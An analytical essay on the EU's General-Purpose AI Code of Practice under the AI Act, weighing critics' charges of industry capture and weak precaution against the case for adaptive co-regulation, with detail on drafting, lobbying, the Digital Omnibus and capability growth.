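# AI co-regulation through codes of practice: weak precaution or adaptive governance?

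## What co-regulation is and how the EU's Code for general-purpose AI works

In co-regulation, a law sets duties, and public and private actors share the work of specifying or enforcing them. The European Union chose this approach for companies that build general-purpose AI models. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many tasks and go into many products. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places broad duties on the companies, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 ("the Code") sets out in detail how a company can fulfil them. A company may decline to sign the Code, but it must still fulfil the duties.

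People disagree about whether this is a good way to regulate AI. Critics say that a code gives developers a second chance to weaken rules the legislature has already settled, so the caution that lawmakers intended is lost in the drafting. Defenders reply that no legislature can write technical detail for a technology that changes every few months, and that the people who know most about these models work for the companies that make them. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) predicted that the rules would stay controversial as many countries move away from hard regulation of AI, but still found vital lessons in them for the rest of the world. Part of the disagreement comes from confusion about the Code's legal effect, and some of that confusion appears in reference works.

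### Between self-regulation and statute

Under self-regulation, companies write rules and apply them to themselves with no law behind them, as with published AI principles. With ordinary statute, the legislature writes the detailed rules and an authority enforces them. In a 2003 agreement on better law-making, the EU institutions placed co-regulation between the two, as a system in which the legislator sets the objectives and entrusts recognised parties, such as companies or associations, with achieving them. European product safety law has worked similarly since the 1980s, with standards bodies supplying the technical detail. Verfassungsblog (2025) calls co-regulation the core strategy of the AI Act as a whole.

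The EU's codes of practice in digital policy began close to self-regulation and gradually gained legal backing. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an article from early 2025, traces this development from a 2016 code on illegal hate speech to a 2018 code on disinformation, which drew criticism because it had no enforcement mechanism. A stronger disinformation code followed in 2022, and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, then gave such codes a formal role.

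Both camps borrow their vocabulary from older debates. Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The classic account, economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argues that industries often seek regulation and shape it to their own benefit. Ethics-washing means gaining credit or lighter scrutiny from ethical commitments that do not change conduct. Ben Wagner's *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) examines this practice and treats corporate talk of ethics as a way to avoid binding law. Critics of negotiated rules also speak of the lowest common denominator, a rule set at the level that the least willing party whose agreement is needed will accept.

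Defenders of co-regulation start from the pacing problem, in which a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Gary Marchant traced the problem both to science speeding up and to legislatures and courts slowing down. The defenders' remedy is adaptive governance. Thomas Dietz, Elinor Ostrom and Paul Stern developed the idea in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (2003) for fisheries, forests and other shared resources, whose managers must keep changing the rules as conditions and knowledge change. In AI policy the term is used more narrowly for regulation designed to be revised on a planned cycle as evidence arrives.

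### Two meanings of weak precaution

Precaution means acting against a serious possible harm before anyone has established how likely it is. Risk theorists distinguish a weak and a strong principle, and "weak" here is a technical term, not a criticism. The standard statement of the weak principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 UN conference on environment and development. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. The strong principle also shifts the burden of proof. In the Wingspread Statement of 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists held that whoever proposes an activity should have to show that it is safe.

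In the dispute over codes of practice, "weak precaution" is also an accusation that the caution is feeble, with vague commitments, generous exceptions and too little checking. A regime can be weak in one sense but not the other. A regulator who follows the weak principle can still order expensive safeguards on thin evidence, and a regime that formally requires proof of safety can be feeble if officials accept any proof they receive.

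The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models sit near the weak end of the technical scale of precaution. They require companies to assess and mitigate "possible" risks, so a company cannot wait for proof of harm before acting. But companies do not need a regulator's permission to release a model, and they do not have to prove that it is safe. Critics who object only that the Code does not make developers prove safety are therefore objecting to the Act, since the Code could hardly impose a burden that the legislature did not. The other criticism, that the Code calls for less caution than the Act, is the one that bears on co-regulation.

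### The duties and the route to a code

The duties themselves are short. In the consolidated text that the law firm Osborne Clarke published as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they take up barely two pages. Article 53 applies to every provider, the Act's word for a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing, and hand it over when the authorities ask;
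- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the opt-outs by which rightsholders reserve their works;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless their model carries systemic risk, which the Act defines as large-scale risk from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold as carrying systemic risk.

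For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four further duties. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the hardware it runs on. Almost everything of substance is still open, including how many tests are enough, when a risk is low enough to release the model, and what protection is adequate against a foreign intelligence service, so whoever settles these questions decides how cautious the law is in practice.

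Article 56 gives that job to codes of practice. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, must "encourage and facilitate" the drafting of codes that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. For systemic risk, this means identifying the types and sources of risk and the measures for managing those risks in proportion to their severity and probability. The AI Office may invite providers to take part in the drafting, while civil society groups, academics and independent experts "may support the process", a difference in standing that critics have noticed.

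A finished code has no legal effect until the authorities have assessed whether it covers the duties. Under the 2024 text, the AI Office did this jointly with the AI Board, on which each member state has one representative, and they published a favourable assessment of the Code on 1 August 2025. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law by the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, now gives the assessment to the Commission alone, which must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

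After the assessment, providers can sign the Code and may then rely on it to demonstrate that they comply. The Code has a chapter each on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns systemic risk. A provider can sign some chapters and not others, as Elon Musk's company xAI did when it signed only the safety and security chapter, but it must show compliance by other means for the chapters it leaves out. Every provider must use the AI Office's template for the public summary of training content, whichever chapters it signs, if any, because the Office wrote the template itself and kept it out of the Code.

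A company that does not sign the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" under Article 53. The European Commission (2025) explains in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* that it expects such a provider to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. The provider may also face more requests for information and for access to test its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it works. A company that refuses the Code may therefore still be measured against it, so the Code has more reach than the word "voluntary" suggests.

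### What a signature is worth

Several commentators have overstated the legal reward for signing. The OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026), an entry in its AI policy database, states that compliance with the Code "creates a presumption of conformity". *The AI Act's GPAI Code* makes the same claim. Such a presumption would mean that the law treats a provider as compliant unless the authorities show otherwise, which would be a large concession in return for a signature.

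The text of the Act does not support the claim. Articles 53 and 55 let providers "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published", but they attach the presumption of conformity only to harmonised standards. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. When the Code took effect, the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models. Under the Code's statement of objectives, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In recital 41 of the Omnibus, the legislators write that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The OECD last updated its entry on 28 July 2026, the day after the Omnibus entered into force.

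In practice, what signatories receive is closer to a presumption than the legal difference implies. The European Commission has announced that it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code, and that it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets fines, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to a European Commission page, signatories also have a standing forum, the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which works on applying the Code coherently. However, the Commission's approach to enforcement is a policy set out in guidelines that it can revise, and nothing in the Act stops it from finding that a signatory followed the Code but still broke the law.

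### The Commission's reserve powers

The 2024 Act gave the Commission two ways to go beyond a voluntary code. It could give a code "general validity" within the Union by approving it through an implementing act (Article 56(6)), a binding measure that a committee of member-state experts votes on. It could also impose common rules if a code failed (Article 56(9)).

The Act did not define general validity, so its meaning was unclear. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* set out two readings. Under the broader one, the Commission could have made the Code binding on every provider, much as the German state can extend a collective wage agreement to employers who never signed it. The narrower reading was only territorial, as in EU data protection law, where general validity lets a code apply across the whole Union. The broader reading mattered for the argument about weak precaution because it would have let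 the Commission bind a large developer that had not signed the Code.

The Omnibus abolished this power. The legislators gave simplification as their reason, arguing that a code with such limited effect did not strictly need approval by implementing act. The change also cleared up an ambiguity in Articles 53 and 55, which refer to an "approved" code without saying which procedure counts as approval. Recital 41 now makes clear that providers can rely on a code that has passed the adequacy assessment. Documents from 2025, including the Commission's guidelines, still describe general validity as available and are out of date on this point.

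The Commission still has the power to impose common rules on all providers, including those that have not signed the Code, but it may use this power only if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office judges a code inadequate. The Code was ready by then and passed its assessment, so neither condition holds today. The amended Article 56 requires the Commission to keep evaluating whether codes achieve their objectives, and a later finding of inadequacy would, on a natural reading, allow it to use the power. The Commission would first have to declare that a text it had already endorsed was failing. The threat of imposed rules was probably strongest during the drafting, when providers knew that the Commission could write the rules without them if the talks collapsed.

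### How the Code came about

Codes of practice entered the AI Act late. The Commission's original proposal of 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models, and ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made that look like a serious omission. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to extend the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose models. The European Parliament preferred specific statutory duties. Neither position included codes of practice. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that opposed "un-tested norms" for such models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Codes then appeared in the final text, after closed negotiations that have no public record.

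The idea seems to have come from governments that wanted lighter rules, but this gives the critics only limited support. The three governments asked for self-regulation instead of statutory duties, while the final Act imposes statutory duties backed by fines and uses the codes only to fill in the details.

The Act allowed nine months for the work, until 2 May 2025. The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, and received 427 submissions to a public consultation. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary at the end of September. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives a higher count of over 1,000 stakeholders, and *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, cites the Commission's figure of nearly 1,400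 for the first round of drafting. Three drafts appeared, in November and December 2024 and in March 2025, each after a round of written comments and meetings. The final version, which contains 40 measures, came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code. The AI Office selected them as unpaid chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Most came from computer science or AI governance, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a majority worked at institutions outside the EU. But two law professors, Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, led the work on the copyright rules. The AI Office had planned to appoint someone to coordinate all the groups but never did, and the Code went from one document to three separately authored chapters in noticeably different styles.

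The chairs of the Code were in an unusual position because they wrote rules for companies to sign and did not need consensus. They could adopt wording that many participants disliked, and they did. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, companies write their own codes of conduct or hire someone to do it, and European standards bodies work by consensus. This difference matters for the charge of capture, because the companies did not draft the rules that they would later sign. They had to influence the text through the chairs, who knew that a code without signatories would be of little use. The AI Office also had influence, since it gave legal advice throughout and would help to assess the result. It is hard for outsiders to tell how these pressures affected the text, because the chairs signed confidentiality declarations that bar them from disclosing details of the drafting until July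 2030 unless the AI Office agrees.

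## The case that codes of practice are weak precaution

Because the companies did not write the Code, critics who say that companies weakened it have to explain how. They often conflate three explanations. The first is capture, in which providers had better access to the drafting than anyone else and more staff to work on it. The second is the lowest common denominator, which requires no privileged access, only the power to withhold a signature that the Commission wants. The third is ethics-washing, which happens after the drafting and depends on what a company gains by signing. Each explanation needs different evidence and a different remedy. Equal access to meetings, for instance, would not reduce a company's power to refuse to sign.

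### Access and resources

Most of the evidence for capture comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation that Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl published in April 2025. They interviewed insiders, several of them anonymously, and analysed lobby papers, including confidential ones that Microsoft and Google had sent to member states. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying. Their findings cover only the first three drafts because they published before the final text existed.

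The investigators found that model providers met the chairs in private workshops. The reported guest list included fifteen US companies, nearly half the total, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. About 350 other organisations could not attend and, according to the investigators' sources, never received the minutes, despite a commitment to share them. In the meetings they could attend, participants had to submit questions beforehand through the polling tool Slido, where others voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or post comments, and could react to speakers only with emojis.

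Several smaller obstacles together made it harder to take part. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants but did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen in order to look for allies. Civil society groups often had only one or two people following the entire process, and short deadlines hit them hardest. They got their own workshop only after the third draft. By then, according to Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19, the organisers were telling them that only minor changes were possible. Chatham House reports that people who otherwise praised the process as inclusive also complained that the speed of the drafting and the technical knowledge it required kept some of them out.

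The Commission rejected the charge. Its spokesperson told Euronews that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had used the same channels (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This is hard to reconcile with workshops for providers only. A better defence is that the legislature chose some of the inequality, since Article 56(3) of the AI Act gives providers a larger role than other groups. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, in which civil society got a place that the Act did not guarantee and providers got direct access to the chairs. But Article 56(3) does not justify leaving the other participants without minutes or a list of names.

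The investigators also looked at the consultants the AI Office hired to help with the drafting: the French firm Wavestone, the Italian firm Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. All three had ties to model providers. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, while working on the Code. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which advertises itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, which pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year.

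Much of the consultants' work was logistical, but insiders said they also reviewed or summarised the written comments used in the drafting. That task matters most because whoever condenses hundreds of submissions influences which objections the drafters notice. The investigators did not show that anyone slanted a summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be politically problematic.

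In June 2025 the two groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration in EU institutions. They said the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the complaint relied on the Commission's tender conditions, which excluded bidders with conflicting interests that could harm their work. In spring 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, listed her three ongoing inquiries into AI, and none of them concerned the consultants, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. No decision on the complaint appears to be public, so the conflict of interest remains an allegation.

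One of those three inquiries did concern access, but to the development of AI standards, which may one day replace the Code. It examined how the Commission ensures transparency in that work. In November 2026, Anjinho asked the Commission to make the work more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Critics who prefer harmonised standards to a code would thus meet a similar problem.

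### Bargaining for signatures

Providers would have had strong leverage even if the process had been perfectly open. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati, who works at the think tank The Future Society, argue that some people in the EU had made the signatures of large technology companies "the currency of the Code's success". Once officials measure success this way, they argue, a provider can dilute the text by threatening not to sign.

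Providers threatened not to sign the Code. Nemitz and Oueslati write that Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before the text was final. Corporate Europe Observatory describes a more conditional position, in which Meta's chief lobbyist ruled out signing unless the Code changed significantly. It also reports that Google cast doubt on its own participation. A civil society representative told the investigators that the Code would be "a joke" without signatures, and expected the drafters to concede just enough to get them. The US government added to the pressure by writing to the Commission that the Code was excessively burdensome. According to Nemitz and Oueslati, the Commission also gave a few leading US companies exclusive access to the latest version near the end of the process, when they were closest to deciding whether to sign and presumably had the most leverage.

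Two features of the process worked against this leverage. The chairs did not need consensus, so no company could veto a provision, and companies that refused to sign had to prove compliance by other means. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was using less power than it had, since it could then have adopted the Code, even in a stricter version, without any signatures. If they are right, the weakness came less from co-regulation itself than from the Commission placing more weight on signatures than the law required.

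The companies' responses also count against the strict claim that the Code was set at the lowest common denominator. Meta refused to sign the final Code, and xAI signed only one of its three chapters. A text set at the level of the least willing provider would have won both of them over completely. A weaker but more plausible claim is that the chairs may have aimed for something that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would accept, since a code without those three would have looked like a failure, and all three did sign.

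### What changed between the drafts

Comparing the drafts is the best available check on both arguments, but it cannot distinguish between them, because a concession is worded the same way whether a company won it by persuasion in a closed workshop or by threatening to walk away. The investigators saw a general softening between the second and third drafts, as obligations became encouragements and firm duties became "reasonable efforts".

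The critics' best example concerns discrimination. The second draft of the code required providers to assess and mitigate a list of systemic risks, including large-scale illegal discrimination, and said they could consider some others. Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical wording, for discrimination to be removed from the mandatory list, and in the third draft the chairs made it optional. Seven MEPs who had negotiated the AI Act then protested to Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commissioner. Agence Europe reported in *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they objected to the "suddenly entirely voluntary" assessment of various risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

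The chairs received a specific request and made exactly that change, as one would expect if capture had occurred. This is not conclusive, because they also had a legal reason to make it. The AI Act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much smaller models can discriminate too. But the same definition expressly covers harm to fundamental rights, so it did not force the chairs to drop discrimination. Van der Geest complained that under the third draft providers had to check for such risks only if they were reasonably foreseeable, and would themselves decide which were. The complaint is fair, although the foreseeability wording comes from the Act.

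The final text recovered some of this ground. It requires every signatory to compile a list of risks that could arise from its model, using broad categories that include fundamental rights, and then to identify which of them are systemic. Non-discrimination appears among the examples. A provider must therefore look at discrimination, which the third draft had left largely to its discretion, but it may still conclude that the risk is not systemic and take it no further. Four risks remain mandatory whatever the provider concludes:

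- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over the model;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

Industry fought hardest over copyright. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, called it the "make or break" chapter in a paper sent to the Swedish government. Early drafts asked providers to carry out copyright due diligence on third-party datasets, which means checking whether the compilers had respected the law. Google and Microsoft objected that this would "reverse the burden of proof". The third draft reduced this duty to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about such datasets, and the chairs dropped it from the final Code. This is a loss for rightsholders, who often cannot find out whether a company has trained a model on their work.

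Another copyright measure, however, became stronger. The third draft committed providers only to reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that a model reproduces protected works. The final Code commits them to appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to prevent infringing output, and to banning infringing uses in their terms. Providers can still argue about what is proportionate, but it is easier to check whether they have installed safeguards than whether they have made reasonable efforts. This change suggests that companies did not simply weaken the copyright chapter from one draft to the next.

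External evaluation is the hardest part of the Code to explain as capture. A source at a non-profit told the investigators that the industry had pushed back against it, though much less forcefully than on copyright. The duty is intrusive because companies must give outsiders access to models that may not be public yet. The final Code nevertheless requires independent external evaluators to test for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. A provider can do without them if its model is at least as safe, for that risk, as one that has already gone through the full process, or if the provider searched early and found nobody qualified. Providers make the case for either exception themselves, so critics have reason to watch how often they use them. Even with these exceptions, the Code's external evaluation requirement goes beyond what the Act spells out.

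Across these changes, companies got much of what they wanted on discrimination and training data, where a strict rule would have cost the most or its legal basis was open to dispute. They got less on safety testing, although they had the same workshops and the same power to refuse. This may be because the chairs of the safety groups were mostly specialists in AI risk who considered testing essential. The companies' influence had limits, and it mattered most for people worried about rights and copyright.

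### Criteria that the provider sets for itself

Signing the code brings a company lighter scrutiny and possibly a lower fine. If the commitments are loose enough, the company can get these benefits without changing what it does, which makes ethics-washing possible. The commitments leave a great deal of room on the safety chapter's central question, which is when a risk is low enough to go ahead.

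Every signatory must assess, for example, the risk that its model could help someone build a biological weapon. The provider first divides this risk into measurable tiers, defined mainly by what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. A tier might begin where a model can guide someone with basic training in biology through laboratory work they could not otherwise do. The provider then chooses the tests, decides which result marks the start of the tier, and adds a safety margin in case its testers have failed to bring out the model's full ability. Finally, it compares the results with its own criteria. It may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back.

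Suppose, using invented figures, that two companies give the same model the same test of laboratory troubleshooting, and it gets half the answers right. Company A has set the tier's boundary at 70% and subtracts a margin of ten points, so it would act at 60%. It releases the model with its existing safeguards. Company B has set the boundary at 50% with the same margin, so it would act at 40%, and its own rules require it to strengthen the safeguards before release. Both companies have followed the procedure in the Code, despite responding differently to the same result.

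The legal scholar Samuel Carey argues that arrangements of this kind let private actors define systemic risk. The Act leaves open how much risk is too much, and the Code leaves that decision to the companies, so the people who profit from a model judge what dangers the public should bear. The argument is strongest for risks outside the list of four, because the provider decides whether they count as systemic as well as whether they are acceptable. For a listed risk such as biological weapons, the provider decides only whether it is acceptable.

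The delegation is also conditional. A signatory has to justify its criteria in a safety framework that it gives to the AI Office, and the Office could tell Company A that 70% is indefensible. Since August 2026 it has been able to back such a judgement with fines. But neither the Act nor the Code gives the Office a starting figure, so it would have to argue from the practice of more cautious companies or from its own research. Outsiders are in a worse position to object, because signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

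The Code's rules on who inside a company answers for risk are similarly loose. Signatories must define and allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October by DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, identifies this measure as the one most in need of clarification and offers a detailed checklist that draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. Such guidance can narrow a provider's discretion over time, but this report came more than a year after companies had begun to sign.

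### A case where the Code asks for less than the Act

The Code's treatment of energy use can be compared directly with the law, whereas most complaints about dilution compare the Code with an earlier draft or with what critics had hoped for. Article 53 requires a provider to document how much energy its model consumes. *Energy and resource efficiency*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that if the figure is unknown, the provider may base it on the computing resources used. The Code's documentation form goes further by exempting providers when they lack "critical information" from the company supplying their computing power or hardware. The Green Software Foundation, a non-profit that promotes less energy-intensive software, calls this exemption a loophole.

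In July 2025, days before the Commission endorsed the Code, Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green MEP who had followed the AI Act through the legislative process, told Virkkunen that the Code's energy consumption exemption violated the Act. He asked the Commission to fix it in its assessment (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). The Commission answered that it could judge only whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not amend it. In October Lagodinsky complained to the Ombudsman, arguing that the exemption made the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*).

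Anjinho opened an inquiry in February 2026. She asked the Commission to address the energy rules and to clarify why it believed it could not assess individual elements of the Code (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). She also asked how it would decide whether to give the Code general validity, a power that the Omnibus abolished while the inquiry was running. She closed the case on 8 October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the AI Act's objectives for energy consumption data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to do so.

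Energy records have little to do with catastrophic risk, and the investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl does not link this exemption to any company's lobbying. The exemption is still more damaging to the Code than its subject suggests, because it shows that a provision can fall short of the Act even without proof of regulatory capture. It also shows that the Commission, on its own account of its role, will approve such a provision if the rest of the Code is good enough. The exemption cannot change the law, so a provider that relies on it may still be in breach of Article 53. But the AI Office checks signatories mainly against the Code, so it would be unlikely to notice a breach.

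## The case that codes of practice are adaptive governance

An updated Code could close the energy exemption without any change to the AI Act. Defenders of codes of practice see this flexibility as the main attraction. Legislators set a broad duty that can stand for years, and others revise the details as the technology changes. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) make the theoretical case for this approach in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. They treat AI as a complex system, like a financial market, in which small changes can have large effects that nobody predicted. In their view, regulators of such a system should keep collecting information and adjusting the rules while holding the underlying goals fixed. They regard the AI Act as hard to amend but list its code of practice among the mechanisms that let it adapt.

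Under adaptive governance theory, regulators should also act early. Kolt and colleagues compare AI with a pandemic, in which closing a border helps most before anyone has complete information about the disease. Adaptive governance is therefore compatible with precaution and may make it easier, since a regulator can more readily impose a safeguard on limited evidence if it can withdraw the safeguard later. This works only if the rules actually change when new evidence arrives.

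### Why defenders keep the detail out of the statute

The AI Act requires state-of-the-art testing, a standard that still applies when the methods change. If the legislature had named particular tests in 2023, companies might now be running tests that every new model passes. Kolt and colleagues noted that by 2025 progress had already made several benchmarks obsolete.

Defenders also point to developers' expertise, without which drafters might require a test that nobody can run. Alexander Peukert, one of the two law professors who led the work on the Code's copyright rules, argues that the companies building the models know best how the models work and what their limits are. He thinks this helps justify the provider-only workshops, as does the fact that only providers bear the duties and can sign the Code.

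Developers' expertise is a good reason to consult them, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much risk the public should bear. Their knowledge also has gaps. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that a model's developer cannot foresee every risk that arises once another company connects the model to its own tools and data. The companies that build on models understand those settings better, yet the AI Act gives them only a supporting role in drafting codes. If expertise is the reason for including developers in the drafting workshops, these companies should have been included too.

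In *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, Cornelia Kutterer, who had spent 15 years at Microsoft, and Theodoros Karathanasis made a detailed proposal for a code that would keep changing. This "living framework" would translate the law into technical terms, record good practice as companies discovered it, and let them promise more than the law demands. Kutterer and Karathanasis wanted separate modules for intellectual property, transparency and risk mitigation, so that drafters could change one without reopening the others. The final code's three chapters come close to this division.

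They feared that companies would stop volunteering extra safeguards if the authorities could punish them for falling short. They suggested a "firewall" between voluntary promises and legal duties, or a safe harbour for companies that try in good faith. This would encourage experiments, but it would also invite ethics-washing by letting companies take credit for promises that nobody enforces. A living framework needs some way to turn successful experiments into duties. The closest mechanism they offered was the power to give a code general validity, which the Omnibus has since abolished.

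### The Code was faster than the standards

The chairs finished the Code late, but before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. By contrast, the Omnibus postponed most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in education or the administration of justice. These rules were due to apply from August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

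A key reason was that the harmonised standards were late. The Commission requested them in May 2023. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, as of mid-2026 the standards were not expected until the last quarter of that year, about three and a half years after the request. The Code took about nine months to draft.

However, harmonised standards are themselves a form of co-regulation, so the comparison cannot show that codes are faster than statutes. It favours having independent experts draft to a deadline over leaving the work to committees that are drawn largely from industry and have to reach consensus. The standards also cover many kinds of system and create a presumption of conformity, so loose wording would do more damage in them than in a code. Even so, the extra years have not settled the hardest question. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the relevant standard offers ways to measure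 an AI agent's accuracy but no threshold at which it is accurate enough to sell.

The Omnibus itself fits the defenders' case less well, and their claim that a statute is too slow to amend now needs qualifying. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 and it took effect in July 2026, so the legislators changed the AI Act in about eight months, slightly less time than the chairs needed for the Code. Postponing a duty is much easier than writing one, though, and the legislators had a deadline of August 2026.

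### Legislatures that wrote their own rules

Several US states have passed laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) without relying on a code of practice. California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

These laws settle some details that the EU legislature left open. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets the deadlines. California's statute sets a deadline of 15 days, and New York's sets one of 72 hours. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The nearest EU equivalent is external evaluation under the Code, which only signatories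 commit to.

The states have gone no further than the EU in deciding how much risk is acceptable. They require developers to publish safety frameworks but let the developers decide most of the requirements in them. Their laws also cover fewer companies. New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that laws aimed at large developers may miss a highly capable agent from a small one. The state laws show that a legislature can set firm deadlines and require audits, but not that it could write anything as detailed as the Code's safety chapter or keep it up to date.

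### What can change in two years

The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission. One way to judge whether that is often enough is to look at how fast AI models' "time horizons" are growing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses this measure. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

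At that rate, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months. Two years contain about 6.7 doublings (24/3.6), or roughly a hundredfold increase. A nine-month redraft spans 2.5 doublings, or nearly a sixfold increase. For comparison, the table also includes the 40 months between the Commission's proposal for the AI Act and the Act's entry into force, and METR's March 2025 estimate of a slower, seven-month doubling time.

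| Interval | Growth with doubling every 3.6 months | Growth with doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-month redraft | 5.7-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Two-year review interval | 102-fold | 11-fold |
| 40 months from proposal to law | about 2,200-fold | about 52-fold |

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. As the difference between the columns shows, they depend heavily on the doubling time, which could change again. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so the trend is weak evidence of a model's ability to help with biological weapons, for instance. A model with a hundred times the horizon is also not necessarily a hundred times as dangerous. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. A hundred times that is 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and timing people on enough tasks of that length to check the result would be impractical.

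At either rate, a code that experts can redraft in nine months falls less far behind than a law that takes 40 months, so the calculation supports the defenders on this point. But it also suggests that most of the adaptation cannot come from scheduled revision. Between reviews, the Code can stay current only if its wording applies to new models without amendment.

Much of the code's wording adapts as the technology changes. Companies that commit to state-of-the-art testing must adopt better tests as soon as they exist, and they must define at least one risk tier that their model has not yet reached. But companies initially decide what the state of the art requires, and the AI Office checks their decisions afterwards. The faster models improve, the more of the adapting happens inside the companies.

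### Interpretation between revisions

By early December 2026, no revised Code had appeared and there was no sign of a review. The AI Office is not late, since two years from publication would be July 2027. It is already collecting material that a review would need. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the Office gave the Act's advisory forum an overview of technological developments, including new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

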